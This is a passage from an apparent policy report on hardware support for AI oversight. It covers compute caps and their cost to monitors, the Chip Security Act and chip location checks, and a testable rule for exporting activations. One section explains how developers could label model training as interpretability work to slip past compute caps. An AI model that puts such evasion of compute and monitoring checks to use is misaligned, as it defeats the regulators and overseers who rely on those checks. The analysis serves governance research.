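The total for a piece of data is the sum of the counts in its log. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Keeping the higher count for each accelerator is safe because counts only go up, so the higher one already includes the lower.

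A log entry needs 16 bytes for the identification number and 12 for the count, so a log covering a million accelerators is about 30 MB. Data from outside the system gets an entry with its hash instead, because otherwise a developer could split a large run into smaller ones and pass the results between them as new data. None of these fields records the purpose of the work, so they can't be used to tell an interpretability experiment from a training run.

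The counter records where data went, which only partly matches the Commission's distinction between diagnostic work and work that improves a model. A monitor on a separate accelerator adds nothing to the model's count unless it sends something back to the training cluster, but even a one-word alarm adds the monitor's whole log. A probe on the training accelerator always counts, because the interlock counts everything that accelerator does.

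A model's operation count could also carry over to the tools for studying it. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ operations, and a log of them stays attached to its weights. An autoencoder trained on the model's activations would inherit that log and start with a count of 10²⁶, even if its own training needed only 10²¹. A cap that stopped all work at 10²⁶ would block the autoencoder immediately. It would also stop the model from serving users, so any workable rule would have to treat finished models separately.

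### Caps on total use

Ansari describes several proposals that would limit what a chip does over time. One would give each chip a usage allowance that falls with every computation. Another, which Ramiah and colleagues proposed as part of a "Global Compute Pause Button", would stop chips after a set number of operations. A third would add licence-based limits to the performance counters already on Nvidia's H100.

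A cap on total compute use would cover far more work than a training threshold, including research and development outside final training runs, serving customers, and monitoring them. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development in 2024. The shares for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%.

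If a licence allows an operator 1.6 × 10²² operations a month, the operator can process a trillion tokens with Llama-3.1-8B, which uses 16 billion operations per token. A monitor that adds 10% to the operations per token raises this to 17.6 billion, so the same licence covers only 909 billion tokens.

| Monitor | Extra operations | Tokens a month | Service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 billion | 0 |
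| Linear probes on all 32 layers | 0.0016% | 999.98 billion | 0.0016% |
| Overhead like that of Anthropic's latest classifiers | 1% | 990 billion | 1.0% |
| The example above | 10% | 909 billion | 9.1% |
| Overhead like that of OpenAI's monitoring | 20% | 833 billion | 16.7% |
| A second model of the same size | 100% | 500 billion | 50% |

Without a cap, the operator could buy 10% more computing power and keep serving everyone, but under the cap it has to give up sales. If it sells tokens for three times what the compute costs, the lost sales make the monitor almost three times as expensive. A chip shortage, such as one caused by export controls, has a similar effect.

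How much oversight work counts toward a compute limit also depends on the unit of measurement. The Beam probe would add almost nothing under a cap on operations, but it runs on a separate fifth GPU, which a cap on the number of chips would count as a 25% increase. For autoencoders, a cap on operations can overstate the added load. One autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B adds 6.7% to the operations but only about 2% to the time when it can use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

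Anyone designing international limits would face the same choices. Belfield has proposed an international AI agency and an agreement on secure chips, and Scholefield and colleagues have proposed a treaty with mutual verification. Ansari's short summary of these plans covers their institutions and enforcement methods, but not how they would treat safety research. Unless a treaty made an exception, a chip that stopped working after a fixed number of operations would halt interpretability experiments as well as training runs.

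### Exemptions and mislabelling

Exempting oversight would remove the penalty but give developers a reason to label other work as oversight. Suppose a licence allows 10²⁶ operations a year and exempts interpretability research. A developer could declare another 2 × 10²⁵ operations as interpretability research and use them to train a model at twice the EU's threshold. The claim wouldn't look suspicious, because the extra operations equal 20% of the limit and OpenAI reports a similar percentage for monitoring alone.

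If a developer passed off large language model training as autoencoder training, the fraud would not show in the arithmetic. Training an autoencoder takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, the same formula the Commission's annex gives for training a large language model. Both consist mainly of large matrix multiplications followed by weight updates. A classifier that detects training from power use or performance counters should therefore flag both.

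A more detailed record, such as a declared list of operations, would help in some cases. An auditor could use it to distinguish an ordinary autoencoder, which has two large matrices and takes activations as input, from a language model, which has dozens of layers with attention. But some interpretability research involves training complete language models, as OpenAI did with its sparse transformers, and an auditor could not tell from the operations alone why a developer was training one.

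### Three possible remedies

A regulator could give every operator a fixed allowance for oversight. With a 10% allowance on top of a cap of 10²⁶ operations, mislabelling could add at most 10²⁵ operations. The right size is hard to choose, because 10% is far more than probes need but only half of what OpenAI's monitoring uses. An allowance that operators could use for anything would amount to a higher cap, and operators that skipped monitoring could still serve more customers. Limiting the allowance to oversight would require someone to check how operators used it.

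Another possibility is to exempt only work that developers declare and auditors check, as Casper and colleagues suggest for training thresholds. An approved monitor would be fairly easy to check, because an auditor can compare its weights against a stored hash. Research would be harder to check because the code changes constantly.

FlexHEG's counter could help here even though it can't identify safety work. If its logs showed that an exempt experiment had sent no data to the chips that train or serve models, the experiment could have improved those models only through what people learned from it. The Commission already excludes that kind of research from its count. Auditors would still have to check that the developer wasn't training and using a hidden model inside the exempt area. Live monitors would need a different rule, because they have to send a signal back to block an answer.

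The simplest remedy is to exempt no oversight work from the cap. Developers would then have no reason to mislabel other work as oversight, and they would have a strong reason to use monitors that need little compute. Linear probes would reduce service negligibly, and even a combination like Anthropic's would reduce it by only about 1%. The rule would be a greater burden on investigations by language models and on large interpretability projects. Raising the cap for everyone would allow more of this work, but each operator could still serve more customers by leaving it out.

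Probes don't need an exemption from a cap on operations. For language-model monitors and interpretability research, an audited exemption with a fixed upper limit seems better than an audit or a limit alone. The audit would discourage developers from mislabelling other work as oversight, and the limit would restrict how much work they could exempt this way if an audit failed.

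## Whether support for oversight should be required

The US government already restricts exports of advanced accelerators, and Congress is close to requiring companies to track the ones they sell abroad. The tracking requirement would cover a chip's location but not the behavior of the model running on it. It is still the nearest precedent for an oversight requirement, because lawmakers and chipmakers have spent 19 months arguing over whether chips should have to report any information.

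### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers taking advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

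The Act leaves the method largely to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the committee approved in March, which may differ from the final text. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Either periodic audits at the customer's site or electronic location checks would qualify. The department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and could take two more years to require them. If the bill becomes law this month, the basic rule could come as late as December 2027 and the stronger one as late as December 2030.

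In an electronic check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with a signature that proves its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 1 millisecond must be within 150 km of the server. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a chip can't seem nearer unless someone has copied its signing key.

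The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, judged these checks to be the most practical method if inspectors follow up the leads. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* called the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warned that policymakers have neglected the method's significant shortcomings. The checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

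Published cost estimates are low but incomplete. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a purely software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO)'s *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would cost the government $12 million over 2026–2031, for the equivalent of ten extra staff. It puts the cost of the Act's private-sector mandate below $214 million a year, but that mandate covers only requests for information. CBO does not count conditions on an export licence as mandates, so the figure excludes whatever chipmakers would spend on tracking.

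There are conflicting accounts of whether chipmakers think tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March, calling the on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warning that rushing them could undermine trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

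Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional for customers, monitors the health, integrity and location of GPUs. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia gave no start date. The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, which shows that tracking works when customers cooperate, but smugglers do not cooperate.

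### Why location is an easier case

A location check needs an occasional short signed reply and exposes none of the data on the chip. Exporting activations from a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B can take 0.5 GB a second, and someone who obtains them may be able to reconstruct what users wrote. Nvidia's ability to meet a location rule is therefore weak evidence that it could easily meet an oversight rule, and reassurances about the privacy of location checks don't apply to exporting activations.

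The Act also covers only exported chips. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run many of their models on chips inside the United States, so an oversight rule attached to export licences would miss much of the most important work. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would verify that licence before the chip could connect. Such a rule could also cover chips in the United States, depending on how Congress wrote it.

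Supporters of the Act have promised that it won't require some functions that strong oversight might need. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch (Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*). The clause would probably cover FlexHEG's interlock, which could hold back an answer until a probe had scored it, but it might not cover a function that only reports information. An earlier draft postponed even telemetry, the automatic reporting of a chip's readings, until after a feasibility study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

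### Access for outside evaluators

No known law, bill or detailed proposal requires accelerators to support probes, activation export or any other way of examining a model. Ansari sorts twenty hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, but uses "monitoring" to mean detecting what people use the computing power for. FlexHEG's designers mention automated oversight of deployed models only as a possible use.

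A new hardware lab set up by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative may produce something closer. The lab aims to turn governance ideas into chip designs and early prototypes, and its researchers are studying how hardware could verify a model's behaviour and safety properties. James Petrie and Naci Cankaya, whose proposals appear earlier, are affiliated with it. The lab expects to release its first design profile in late 2026.

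Rules about evaluators apply to developers, not chipmakers. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators access to their most capable models, those models' chains of thought, and versions with the fewest safeguards. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much such an audit can establish will depend partly on whether the auditor can read a model's activations or only documents and text.

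Researchers think the means of access still need work. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists among its research priorities tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and secure access for independent third parties to support those tests. It also calls for ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of several leading developers, but the document describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy proposal.

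### Five options

A government that wanted more oversight could leave hardware alone, encourage a voluntary standard, favor chips that support oversight when it buys hardware, require monitoring without specifying the method, or regulate chips directly.

| Option | Main cost | Likely delay | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardware rule | Only what developers choose to spend | None | None |
| Voluntary interface standard | Engineers' time | Perhaps 1–2 years | None, though customers can insist on it |
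| Public procurement terms | Higher prices on public contracts | Perhaps 1–3 years | A test before the government pays |
| Duty to monitor by any means | About 1% to 20% of the compute used to serve the model | About 2.5 years | Audits and fines |
| Chip mandate | Design work and dearer hardware | About 3.5–5.5 years for firmware, 5–9.5 for new chips | Tests of each chip design before sale |

The delays are rough estimates. The 2.5 years for a duty to monitor is the time from the Chip Security Act's introduction to its first likely deadline. The figures for a chip mandate are Petrie and Aarne's estimates for FlexHEG plus the 19 months the Act took to reach the defence bill. The figures for standards and procurement are guesses.

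Not requiring hardware support for oversight is reasonable if developers want to monitor their models anyway. Tools such as DMI-Lib have already cut the average overhead of reading activations to a few percent, and commercial interest in speculative decoding gives engineers another reason to improve these tools. But this approach doesn't make an unwilling developer monitor its models or give outside auditors the right to inspect them.

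Every serving engine currently exposes activations in its own way, and the same hook can return the residual stream in one engine and the MLP's output in another. A voluntary standard could fix this by defining the name of each capture point, the number format, and the labels that tie each vector to a conversation and a token. An auditor could then use one tool on many systems, and a later contract or law could use the standard's definitions.

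Governments could put such a standard into their own contracts. An agency that buys servers or rents a model could test the export function before it pays, so enforcement would need no new regulator. Suppliers might well ship the same software to everybody, since maintaining a separate version for one customer is extra work. Companies that don't sell to governments could still ignore the standard.

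A duty to monitor addresses the developer's choice directly and can be met with existing chips. The developer could use probes, language models or whatever else suited the risk. The extra compute varies widely with the type of monitoring, from about 1% for Anthropic's classifiers to 20% for OpenAI's investigations of agents. Small developers may find even a monitor that uses little compute burdensome to build, so a law could at first cover only models above an existing compute threshold.

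Placing the duty on cloud providers would work less well. A provider can't read what a customer runs in confidential mode, so it would have to demand an attested monitor or trust the customer's word. It might also have hundreds of customers using different models, and each model would need its own probe.

For domestic regulation, a duty on developers therefore looks better than a chip mandate. Its main weakness is that a dishonest developer could fabricate the records, which fines and whistleblowers would only partly offset. The duty would be much less useful between rival states, where hardware evidence would matter much more.

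The options can also follow one another. CSET recommends that regulators first let companies try different ways of verifying location, then mandate the most suitable one after a testing period. The same order makes sense for oversight, where there is even less experience to draw on. Regulators would learn what works from a standard and some public contracts before writing a requirement into law.

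### A requirement that a laboratory could test

"Chips must support interpretability" would be useless as a legal requirement because nobody could say whether a chip complied. A testable version might read:

> A server running a covered model must be able to export the residual stream of any one layer for every token, and of all layers for a random 1% of conversations. Each vector must be labelled with its conversation, token position and layer. Export must not reduce throughput by more than 5% or lengthen the median wait for the first token by more than 10%. These limits apply with the operator's usual optimisations and security settings on.

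An H100 running Llama-3.1-8B at full speed in prefill would export about 0.5 GB a second for the single layer and 0.16 GB a second for the sample, or about 0.7 GB a second in total. Even the encrypted link in Nvidia's 2023 confidential mode, at 4 GB a second, could carry that, but not every layer of every conversation, which is why the draft specifies only a sample.

The operator would not have to store all this. In most cases it would run a probe on the vectors and keep only the scores. What the operator should retain, and for how long, is a separate question that involves privacy law as much as AI policy.

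An independent laboratory could run the test as follows:

1. The laboratory chooses a model and a fixed set of prompts. It measures throughput and waiting times with export off, at light load, at heavy load and on long prompts.
2. It picks the layer at random shortly before restarting the server with export on. The manufacturer then can't prepare one fast path for a layer it knows in advance.
3. It repeats the measurements, several times each, and calculates the slowdown.
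4. It runs the same text through slow but reliable research code and compares the vectors, allowing for small rounding differences.
5. It checks that every token has a vector and that no vector carries another conversation's label.

The comparison with research code matters because speed tests miss some failures. They would not catch a hook on the wrong vector or the recorded graphs that silently left out Wei and colleagues' measurement.

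Existing software could probably meet the draft's throughput requirement. In offline tests, DMI-Lib slowed models by 1.9% on average while capturing data at one point in every layer, which is far more than the draft requires. But nobody has published such a test on a frontier model in confidential mode, where failure seems most likely.

The limit on waiting time may be harder to meet. When the probe for Beam shared a GPU with the model, throughput fell by 4.8%, just inside the 5% limit, but the median wait for the first token rose by 34%. That system held back each token until the probe had scored it, which the draft doesn't require. A regulator that wanted probes to block answers would need to allow a longer wait or expect operators to buy extra GPUs. A throughput limit much lower than 5% would be harder to check, because Beam's throughput drifted by up to 1.4% even without a probe.

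This requirement applies to the whole server because the information about which matrices belong to layer 12 is in the serving engine, not the GPU. The manufacturer controls fewer things, and several of them concern confidential mode: whether copies can run in the background, how fast the link encrypts data, and whether two programs can share a GPU. A narrow chip rule could cap how much confidential mode adds to the overhead of export. Nvidia would then have to fix specific obstacles that customers can't remove themselves, and developers would still choose the monitor.

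### Arguments over a chip mandate

A chip mandate would reach more operators than the other options, because rules for a few manufacturers could cover thousands of operators, including ones the regulator had never heard of. The oversight function would also already be in place if an investigator needed it at short notice after an incident. But the mandate wouldn't ensure that anyone used the function, and a developer that didn't want to monitor its model could leave the function off.

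Lawmakers would also need to decide which chips the mandate covers. Aarne and Petrie distinguish comprehensive deployment, which would put FlexHEG in every chip above some level of performance, from targeted deployment, which would depend on who uses a chip and for what. An oversight mandate based only on performance would cover gaming GPUs and scientific computers that never serve a large model, so lawmakers would probably want to exempt them. A rule based on use would be more precise, but a manufacturer can't always predict where a chip will end up.

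On Nvidia's GPUs, software already provides most of the support that oversight needs, which is a good reason not to require new circuits for probes. Software can do much less on chips with a model's weights built into their circuits, because an update can't add access for oversight later. If such chips became common for frontier models, the case for a design requirement would be stronger than it is for GPUs.

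Chips may also outlast the monitoring methods that a law was written for. A data centre can keep its accelerators for several years, whereas the best way to monitor a model may change in months. Petrie and Aarne designed FlexHEG so that developers and governments could update its checks as technology and governance needs change. The draft requirement above is meant to avoid the problem more simply, by specifying which data an accelerator must output and how fast, instead of naming a particular probe. It would still need revision if developers moved to models without a residual stream. Updates also create a risk, because anyone who could sign a false one might switch monitoring off or use it for another purpose.

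Security is a more serious objection. A thief or an intelligence agency could also use a path that lets an overseer read activations. The dispute over chip location shows how quickly such suspicions arise. In July 2025, before Congress had required anything, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could report their location and be shut down remotely, as Schneier (2025) recounts in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reply that their bill forbids kill switches and that a location check exposes no customer data. Neither reply resolves the objection to activation export, because it would expose far more data than Jo and colleagues used to recover conversations.

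A better reply is to keep the path inside the server. The requirement could ban remote connections to the path, leave the encryption keys with the operator, and let only a probe's scores leave the protected machine in normal use. An auditor who needed more could request the activations of particular conversations under the legal process that already applies to their text. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a dishonest operator could still misuse the function on its own customers, though such an operator can usually read their text already.

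Some buyers may not accept these assurances. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* (DQIndia, March 2026) argues that a tracking mandate would make American technology look as if the US government controlled it, and CSIS warns that badly designed rules could erode the trust that American chipmakers' dominance depends on. If foreign buyers switched to Chinese accelerators, the mandate would no longer reach the systems it was meant to cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also argues that tracking doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips.

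Some evidence points the other way. Nvidia's chief executive told senators in December that smugglers are moving computers with its chips into China, so demand there is strong enough for people to break the law. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at a server supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval for GPUs, although he worried that the new export rules would slow business. Both examples concern location, and both come from a period when Nvidia's chips have few equals. Buyers might object more to a function that can read their conversations, or they might have better alternatives by the time new hardware arrives.

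Much of this problem comes from attaching the rule to exports. If the EU, for instance, required any server used to offer a frontier model to Europeans to have the export function, the rule would apply equally to American and Chinese chips, and switching suppliers would bring no advantage within that market.

The last objection is that access to activations does not make interpretability reliable. Meyoyan and Del Corro's probe became much less accurate on prompts from a new source, and Barez and colleagues warn about false confidence from partial understanding. A regulator could collect probe scores for years and learn little from them, while the developer pointed to its compliance as proof of safety. This is a strong argument against requiring a particular probe or treating a low score as a safe harbour, but a weaker one against access, because researchers need activations from models in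 real use to find out where probes fail. An auditor could run a new probe on the 1% sample and compare its alarms with those of a language model that reads the same conversations.
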